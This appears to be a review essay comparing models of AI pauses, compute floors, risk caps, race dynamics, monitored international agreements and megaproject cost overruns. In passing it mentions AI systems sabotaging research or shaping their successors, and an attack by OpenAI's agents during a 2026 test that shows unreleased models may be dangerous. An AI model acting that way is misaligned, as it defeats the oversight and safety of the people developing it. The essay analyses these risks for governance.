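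Compute floors, which reserve most of a company's compute for customers and safety research, would allow some development. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would have companies publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that secretly used its safety compute to make models stronger would then be funding research its competitors could copy. The project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

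Instead of setting floors, a company could use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The lag would slow the feedback by which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage the research or shape its successor to suit its own aims.

The project's ideal is a cap on risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how dangerous each company's operations are, and the government would forbid more than, say, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company could then keep developing quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer but more expensive methods. The main weakness is the cap's reliance on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse.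 The project acknowledges that 1 percent a month is enormously high. US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

Gan modeled versions of these rules, each adjusted to delay development by up to a year. He included two versions of the pause, one in which the compute that would have gone to capability research goes to safety research and one in which all compute goes to customers. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a baseline of 75 percent.

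| Rule | Safety research as productive as in the worked example | A quarter as productive | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, freed compute to safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Cap on monthly risk | −10.5 | +24.5 | – |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |

A pause does far more good when the company puts the freed compute into safety research. If that research is productive, pauses with and without it differ by more than 40 points, even though both involve the same halt to capability research. The AI Futures Project would like to include safety research in its simple pause, but worries that capability research would be labeled as safety research. Gan's figures suggest that solving this problem is worth considerable effort.

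When nobody learns, the floors raise risk because they only lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. The lag does more harm than the floors, although both cause the same maximum delay. In Gan's version of the lag, the company does its research with models that are 21 months old. These models are furthest behind the newest ones when progress is fastest, near the end of the period, so most of the extra months come when the company already has very dangerous models.

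A cap on monthly risk can raise total risk because it limits each month separately. When research is weak, the company can obey the cap only by going very slowly, and a lower hazard over many more months can add up to a larger total. In Gan's scenario, the cap is about 0.049 a month for three companies together. A hazard that stayed at the cap for 30 months would amount to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

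The size of the effect depends partly on how Gan makes the comparison. In the table, he holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent however poor the research is. If cutting research productivity to a quarter instead raises the full-speed risk to 98 percent, a cap at the original level adds less than one percentage point. In both versions, the cap does not reduce the risk when research is that weak.

### What it takes to keep a cap and a deadline

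A regulator would probably want to promise that monthly risk stays below a cap and that the country's companies do not fall too far behind. Gan asks when both promises are possible. With no safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model in his scenario would be 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity of the worked example, each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research, so the company would need about 17 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of a year. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as in the worked example, the company could not meet the cap in time even with all its compute in safety research.

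Gan proposes that the company use all its compute for safety research for a year, then follow its original development schedule a year late. Its compute will have quadrupled by then, so development will take an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the worked example. At that level, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

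Under this plan, customers would receive nothing for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as in the worked example, the company could spend seven and a half months learning and serve customers from then on, and they would lose only about 4 percent. Better measurements of what safety research achieves would therefore reduce what customers lose in a pause and make the pause easier to plan.

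These two productivity limits stay the same when the estimated danger is lower. Gan repeated the exercise with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, tightened the cap in proportion, and got 0.57 and 0.69 each time. The limits do depend on whether what researchers learn from early models remains useful for later ones. If half of this knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff period, the learn-first plan needs slightly more productive research than in the worked example.

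### Early or late

The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff period. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous then, and that extra time is more useful because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. It criticises its own compute floors because a fixed percentage yields most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels. In Gan's model, delaying early is often better, because knowledge gained at the start makes every later step safer, and the company gains it while its current AI is still comparatively safe.

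Gan tests the project's reasoning by changing two assumptions. In each case, the company pauses for twelve months, moves its capability research compute to safety research, and then returns to its original pace. The best time to pause is at the beginning if safety research is equally productive throughout, and also if it becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If productivity stays constant but only half of early knowledge carries over to the final models, the best date moves to month 2, with almost no gain over starting at once. Waiting helps noticeably only when both assumptions change together. The best date is then month 9, and the pause cuts the risk by 48 points instead of 45.

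A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting to pause. If takeoff lasts 36 months and both assumptions change, the best time to pause is month 26, and the gain over an immediate pause is about six points. Waiting also helps more when the danger continues after takeoff, because knowledge gained late then protects people for years.

The disagreement depends largely on whether later models make safety research much more productive and whether lessons from weaker models go out of date. Anthropic's models outdid two human researchers on one safety problem, which suggests that help from AI is growing. Nobody knows how much of today's safety knowledge will apply to much stronger systems. In Gan's examples, pausing at the start is never more than about six points worse than pausing at the best date, whereas a pause that begins in the last month of his basic scenario increases total risk. If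 the best date is uncertain, pausing too early seems the smaller mistake in his model.

Gan measures "early" from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, so we can't tell from his results whether to pause before then. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for that milestone between 2027 and 2030, and all are confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly that point. Some think starting today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They agree on trying moderate restrictions now, so that governments and companies learn how to run them.

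### When waiting has its own dangers

Gan counts only catastrophes that AI causes. Other models also count what people lose by not having advanced AI, and in these, a delay can make AI safer and still be a mistake. The simplest, which Damon Binder published in 2021, is about when to launch a superintelligence if humanity also faces other causes of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the result, waiting is best as long as another year would increase the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than that year's risk of extinction from something else.

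Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting the first year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent, against a 0.1 percent loss from other extinction risks, so waiting is clearly right. The gain from each further year shrinks as the launch becomes safer. After about 38 years, the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent and the gain from another year of waiting equals the loss.

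Bostrom's paper uses a similar calculation but counts ordinary deaths. He asks what would maximize the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, which means an annual risk of death of about 2.5 percent. He supposes that with a safe superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend their remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase their life expectancy even at a 97 percent risk of extinction.

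With the option of waiting, the best time to launch in his basic model is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the annual risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the annual risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk of launching. The table shows the formula's results for a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes | Risk at which to launch | Best waiting time |
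|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (at once) | 0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, it is better to launch at once, because people would die of old age while the launch became barely safer. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

With the same starting risk and the same 10 percent rate of progress, Binder's rule gives a wait of 38 years and Bostrom's gives nine. Almost all of the difference comes from what each counts as the danger of waiting. Binder counts the risk of human extinction, which I set at 0.1 percent a year in the example, while Bostrom counts each living person's own risk of death, at 2.5 percent a year. The disagreement is mostly about whose loss matters, so research on AI safety could not resolve it.

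In Bostrom's model, the best launch date moves later if people care less about years in the distant future. For example, a discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the nine-year wait to about eleven. The date also moves later if people dislike risking the years they already expect to have. It moves earlier if life after the launch would be better, or if the model gives extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

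### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a version of his model in which the rate of safety progress changes. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so safety progress is moderate. Once a system is ready, they can examine it directly and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the old rate, and very little after that. In this version, the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means pausing for a few months or a few years after AGI exists but before releasing it widely. It can even be worth speeding up earlier development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

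He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Researchers test it each time they have cut its risk by a further fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results. The developer should launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. A pause of fixed length can't adjust to test results, but the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad one.

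Bostrom assumes both the burst of progress and that an undeployed system can wait safely. In his basic version, the AGI poses no extra danger until someone launches it. Gan assumes that waiting is dangerous. Just before the end of his full-speed takeoff, the state hazard alone is 0.60 a month, so a company that stopped there would face a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month if the hazard stayed at that level. This difference is the main reason late pauses look good in Bostrom's model and terrible in Gan's.

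How well developers can contain an unreleased model therefore matters a great deal. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 happened during a test, so a developer can't assume that a model is harmless until its release. Bostrom accounts for some of this danger in another variation, where the arrival of AGI-level systems doubles everyone's risk of death. This shortens the best pause somewhat without eliminating it.

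All these calculations assume that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom stresses that nobody can, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. Some would make a later, more useful pause less likely. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, those who gave them lose credibility, and AI companies may unite against safety researchers.

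Other problems would make the pause itself less safe than it looks. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, with less openness and more interest in destructive uses. Badly written rules could make people spend time on paperwork that they would otherwise spend on the real dangers. An economic recession could make people more hostile to one another, and opponents of AI could turn to political violence.

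Bostrom puts no probabilities on any of these, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. But it does include effects that the equations leave out. In Gan's terms, a pause that drives research underground lowers the growth of S, and one that moves it to careless developers raises h and k. Bostrom has the fewest objections to a leading company pausing by itself and using up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. However, he notes that present leads are only a few months.

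### Objections to counting only people alive today

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of existing people count. On this view, the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. He says that he is examining only one perspective, leaves the alternative for later work, and denies that any particular policy follows. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this disclaimer a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when policymakers may use it as a reason to hurry.

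The result depends heavily on this restriction. On a view that gives great weight to future generations, the danger of waiting is closer to Binder's small risk of extinction than to the 2.5 percent risk of an individual's death, and the best wait in the example above is decades long. Bostrom's short delays therefore offer little guidance to anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake.

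Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out because the young care about the old and the old about the young. He leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue. Häggström suspects that most people would find an offer of a thousand years of life absurd if it came with even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, though he gives no survey evidence. If he is right, maximizing expected years of life would mean launching AI in cases where the people meant to benefit would refuse.

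Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks it would be too much to require every person on Earth to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, but he would require the support of a solid majority of the world's population. This requirement can't be added to the model as another number. If a patient refuses an operation, a surgeon may not perform it, even after correctly calculating that it would lengthen the patient's expected life.

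## Models in which a rival keeps going

A pause can make a company's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but still raise the risk to the world if a less careful rival gets ahead in the meantime. Researchers study this problem with race models, in which each player decides how much speed to give up for safety, knowing that the others face the same choice.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where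 e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team takes just enough risk to stay ahead. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.0 and an enmity of 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If it raised its safety level to 0.8, its own AI would carry a risk of only 20 percent, but the other team could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which carries a risk of more than 70 percent.

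In this model, more enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. More information also raises it. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities. This seems to count against inspections, which reveal how close a rival is, but the model leaves out the main reason for inspecting a rival because the teams choose only once and cannot respond to what they see.

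### When it pays to hold back

Some later models make restraint look hopeless. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses while its opponent continues therefore always becomes less secure. This definition gives no weight to avoiding a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does count the catastrophe, and its players still race however large it is. The prospect of a large loss normally makes an investor wait, but waiting gives little protection from a catastrophe that a rival can cause just as easily.

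*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting the harm from losing control exceed the benefit of winning. Two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race if they consider the harm from a catastrophe small enough, and both pause out of self-interest if they consider it very large. Between these extremes, in some cases each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

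Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium look limited, but argue that they are improving because people increasingly fear AI. Their evidence comes mainly from open letters and opinion polls, which are a weak guide to how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing a race. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

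The players in these models choose only once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and there is a hazard whenever the more capable company is above it. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When it is high, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

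At intermediate hazards, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down until a determined rival has caught up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. It therefore races, although both companies would earn more if both held back. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies keep new models secret for longer, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Information helps in this model, unlike in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, because the companies can act on it.

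In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint fails if it starts too late. A leader already far above the safety threshold prefers to keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up. But the model fixes the rate of safety progress in advance, so companies can't use a pause to learn faster.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to his single-developer model and keeps the same hazard equation. The second country is six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge it gets from the leader. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in the United States. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, about 10.6 percent in his main example.

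Diffusion therefore fades as the gap closes and less is left to copy. Suppose a follower is 30 units behind a halted leader and initially gains 5 units a month, 4 from diffusion and 1 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But diffusion adds only 2 units a month once the follower has closed half the gap, and almost nothing just before it catches up, so it needs about twelve months.

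In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs twelve months to catch a halted leader. He inferred the 81 percent from the AI Futures Project's estimates, which put the American lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. In a simplified version with constant research speed, a four-month lead would imply that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent.

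A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, this takes only about 0.85 percent of the leader's compute. But the gap still shrinks, so the leader would have less time to react if it later had to stop. The best rule for the leader's companies if there were no foreign rival would put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research, which would let an actual rival overtake after about 14 months.

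### How a safer leader can make the world less safe

In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. The table shows how rules that bind only the leader would change this. The second and third columns show which country's AI causes the catastrophe. Their figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Rule for the leader | Caused by leader's AI | Caused by follower's AI | Global risk | Global risk if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
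|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
| Compute floors | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Lag on research models | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

A cap on monthly risk or a lag on research models makes the leader itself somewhat safer, but both rules raise global risk when the follower races. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, so the follower catches up and two countries hold very dangerous models for many months. Compute floors do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

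This result depends on the assumption, in the main version of Gan's model, that the danger from both countries ends once either completes the takeoff period, for instance because the winner's AI can defend against the other's. Every month of delay for the leader therefore prolongs the danger from the follower. If the follower's AI instead remains dangerous until the follower also finishes, the cap leaves global risk at about 99 percent and the lag lowers it slightly.

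The 12-month pause with safety research looks very good in the main version partly because of another assumption, that the follower's AI poses no danger until it reaches the capability at which the leader stopped, which takes exactly as long as the pause. If the follower's AI were dangerous earlier, the pause would do less good.

If the danger continues until both countries finish, the same pause still leaves a risk of 94 percent. That figure falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, so a leader that pauses has good reason to publish its safety research. It also has reason to guard its capability research. Halving the diffusion of that research to the follower would lengthen the catch-up time to about 15 months. In the main version, global risk would then fall from 29 to 25 percent with the same pause, and to 18 percent if the leader used the extra time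 for a longer pause. The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead could grow during a slowdown if companies used the time to stop foreign governments from stealing their models.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

A pause by both countries could last longer than 12 months, since neither would fall behind the other. The main version of Gan's model gives a global risk of 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36, if nobody cheats.

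To find out whether governments would comply, he assigns a value to each outcome. A country gets 3.2 if it secretly resumes development and the other doesn't respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time can restart, which leaves both with 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent, because

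0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

Gan calls the time limit on such an agreement its clock. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, even though neither country uses them to build stronger models. In his example, compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can do its secret research faster and close the same gap sooner. The other country then has less time to detect the cheating and must monitor more intensively, at greater cost.

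| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time after a secret restart | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the value of cooperating falls to 1.0, the same as racing, and after that neither country would pay for the monitoring. If restarting took a month instead of happening at once, that point would come at month 14.8.

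Countries could extend the agreement by having the follower also commit to as much safety research as the leader does. This makes the mutual pause safer and therefore more valuable to both, so cooperation holds until month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, the calculated limit would be month 31.8, but the calculation doesn't apply that late in the planned 36-month pause because the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible.

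A leader has less time before a similar rival catches up. A follower with as much compute as the leader, relying only on its own research, closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, two such countries cannot reach any agreement.

### Plan A and an international halt

Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5 percent of the existing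 chips.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but the comparison is only rough. His pause begins when AI can automate software engineering, whereas Plan A's begins around the end of his takeoff period. China and the United States would also be closer to equal by then, because they would raise the permitted capability level together. What Plan A calls total research transparency, described in *Total research transparency would be nice*, would let each country see all of the other's AI research. Both changes give each side less time to respond.

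A secret project under Plan A, however, would have only the hidden chips. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but it can be worked out from his equations. Suppose a country hides 1.5 percent of its chips, uses all of them for capability research, and needs as much progress as an unrestrained project makes in the first year of takeoff. If the hidden stock never grew, this would take about eight years, whenever the country began. If the stock doubled every six months, it would take 33 months if the country began at the start of the pause, but three months if it began five years later. Preventing new chips from being hidden is therefore more important than finding every chip already hidden. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to give a country a decisive advantage.

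Improved methods would gradually shorten this time even if no more chips went missing. Astral Codex Ten says the deal can last only decades, partly for this reason and partly because it could collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

If a government withdrew openly, it could use all the chips in its own data centres instead of a hidden 1.5 percent. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast takeoff once an agreement ended. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to keep either side from gaining by leaving. That would address the overhang problem in an open withdrawal, provided each side believed the other could and would destroy the chips. After such destruction, any hidden chips would make up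 a much larger share of those left.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a longer stop. The development and use of frontier AI would halt worldwide until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which may take decades. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology to monitor AI work and stop it on demand. In Gan's model, this preparation would help an agreement last, because it would make monitoring cheaper and let governments respond faster.

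To last for decades, the halt would also have to limit chips and probably the spread of better methods. The institute's team considers its proposal an incomplete strategy that would be difficult to implement. How to use chip controls for a long moratorium is still one of the team's research questions.

### Does the clock depend on invented numbers?

Nobody has measured what a mutual pause or a successful breakout would be worth to the American or Chinese government. Gan writes that no evidence guides his values for survival and strategic control, and he chose the monitoring costs for illustration, so the 18.9-month limit is not a forecast. A defender of the model could reply that these numbers affect only the date, not the direction. Gan proves that as long as the follower's research capacity grows and both countries' capabilities stay frozen, the follower's catch-up time falls steadily towards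 zero. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the limit moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The proof is sound, but it depends on growth in the compute or methods that a cheat could use. An agreement that stopped this growth would keep the delay from running out, as the example of the fixed hidden stock shows, while one that only slowed the growth would make the delay last longer.

The proof that a shorter response time ends an agreement also assumes that monitoring costs and the value of cooperation stay the same. In Gan's example, a 17 percent cut in monitoring costs would keep cooperation worthwhile at month 24. Inspectors could plausibly become that much more efficient in two years, though cheats could also get better at hiding.

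With different values, an agreement can even become easier to sustain at first. The game assumes a 40 percent risk if both countries race, compared with 80 percent in Gan's own simulation. When he uses the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous at the start that the leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

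Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake it, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out all 36 months before restarting. If the two governments cared only about who finishes first, the follower would gain nothing by cheating, and its shrinking catch-up time would not threaten the agreement.

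## Statistics on large projects: what delay does to cost and schedule

Most numbers in the formal models are assumptions, because nobody has measured the hazard of an AI project. Researchers have much better records of the budgets and schedules of railways, software systems and weapons. These records cover only money and time, so they can't show whether a pause makes a project safer. They can give some idea of what a delay costs, but projects in trouble tend to run both late and over budget, so it's hard to tell how much of the extra cost the delay caused.

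### How far large projects miss their budgets

Bent Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) uses the word "megaproject" for a venture that usually costs at least a billion dollars, needs many years of planning and construction, brings together several public and private organisations, and affects millions of people. Examples include high-speed railways, dams, the Olympic Games and national health computer systems.

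Flyvbjerg's best-known data come from transport. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) examined 258 projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices. It compared each project's actual construction cost with the forecast made at the decision to build, after removing inflation. By this measure, a road forecast at $100 million that costs $120 million has an overrun of 20 percent.

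| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

In a sample of transport projects, nine out of ten cost more than forecast, and forecasts did not improve over 70 years. The average project in the sample was worth only about $350 million, so most were not megaprojects. Some overruns were far above average. The Channel Tunnel cost 80 percent more than planned, Boston's Big Dig road tunnels 220 percent more, and the Sydney Opera House 1,400 percent more.

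Other samples show lower average cost overruns. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average of 16.5 percent, with projects ranging from 40 percent under budget to 164 percent over. Almost a third of the Dutch projects were up to 20 percent under budget. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review of earlier research, describes a study with an average of 7.9 percent, in which smaller projects had larger percentage overruns.

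Flyvbjerg estimates that about one megaproject in ten stays on budget, one in ten finishes on time and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. He multiplies these figures to conclude that only one in a thousand does all three. The true share is probably higher, because the multiplication assumes that the three outcomes are independent, and a project that finishes on time is more likely to stay on budget. *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) also attributes to Flyvbjerg a failure rate of 99.5 percent, or one success in 200.

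### Software and the long tail

Software projects have a different pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, and has both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates because a minority went far over. In the most extreme case, a project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

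The large overruns roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than double their estimate, the fitted curve implies that about 41 percent cost more than four times the estimate and 16 percent more than eight times. With this distribution, a few extreme projects can shift the average of a whole sample, so the average is a poor guide to how large the next project's overrun might be.

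Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail is long because the parts of a software system depend on one another. A fault in one part forces changes in others, which can cause further faults. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce large overruns, though this doesn't prove that chain reactions caused the overruns in the data.

None of these software projects began as a megaproject. The average budget was $6.6 million and the largest was $593.5 million. The sample also leaves out all cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record final figures for them. This probably makes the overruns look smaller than they are. It also means that a project that a company paused and then abandoned would not appear in the data.

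### Over budget compared with what?

Critics, most prominently Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, argue that many so-called overruns come from building something bigger or better than originally planned. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes a debate between "evolution theorists", who blame changes in scope, and "psycho strategists" such as Flyvbjerg, who blame over-optimism and deception by planners. According to Walsh and Walker, in *Re-evaluating Megaproject Cost Overruns*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also accuse Flyvbjerg of picking convenient results, of including projects worth as little as 1.5 million, and of lacking a consistent standard for measuring cost.

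Walsh and Walker studied three megaprojects in the Gulf whose final costs were between 17 and 113 percent above the contract price. They conclude that even a project that costs more than twice its contract price may not be over budget, because the owner may have ordered much more after the contract was signed. Their evidence is thin, since they asked the cost consultants on eight projects for data and got it for three. Those consultants are well placed to explain the changes but may be too close to the projects to judge them.

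In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg accepts that scope changes raise costs but argues that the root cause of overruns is that planners keep underestimating how much a project's scope will change. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, similarly treats scope changes as a foreseeable risk that estimates should include.

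The same disagreement came up over two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links. Their managers preferred a later budget as the baseline, so that design changes politicians had approved, for example to protect the environment, would not count as overruns. In *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003), Flyvbjerg and his co-authors instead used the estimate at the time of the decision to build, because that is the international standard.

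The best baseline depends on the question. Flyvbjerg's measure suits a parliament deciding whether to build a bridge, because the parliament needs to know how much it will eventually pay. Measuring the cost of a delay requires comparing the same bridge built quickly and slowly. Suppose a government uses an extra year to add a railway deck for $300 million. The $300 million would count as overrun under Flyvbjerg's measure, on a project that took a year longer, even though the government got a railway for the money. Conversely, if the owner drops half the features and then meets the original budget, the project appears successful under the same measure.

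### What an extra year costs

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether transport projects that take longer have larger overruns. They measured duration from the decision to build until operations began, and had this figure for 111 of their 258 projects. They left out ten projects that took 13 years or more, because these did not fit a straight line. For the other 101, the best-fitting line was

overrun in percent = 0.4 + 4.64 × years.

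Each extra year of project duration was associated with an overrun 4.64 percentage points larger. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.10 to 7.17, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But duration accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in overruns between projects.

Part of the apparent effect comes from differences between regions. Projects outside Europe and North America had much larger overruns at any given duration, so a single line fitted to all the data is too steep. When the researchers gave each region its own starting point, the estimated increase fell to 3.28 points a year, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 5.97. They consider this figure more relevant for a specific project, since its planners know where they are building.

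As an example, take a European bridge with a forecast cost of $2 billion. The European line is

overrun in percent = 14.2 + 3.28 × years.

The expected overrun is 33.9 percent ($678 million) if the bridge takes six years and 37.2 percent ($743 million) if it takes seven. The extra year is associated with about $66 million of extra cost (confidence interval $12 million to $119 million), or $93 million if the equation leaves out regions. Either amount is small compared with the differences between individual projects. One standard deviation for bridges and tunnels would be more than $1.2 billion on a bridge of this size.

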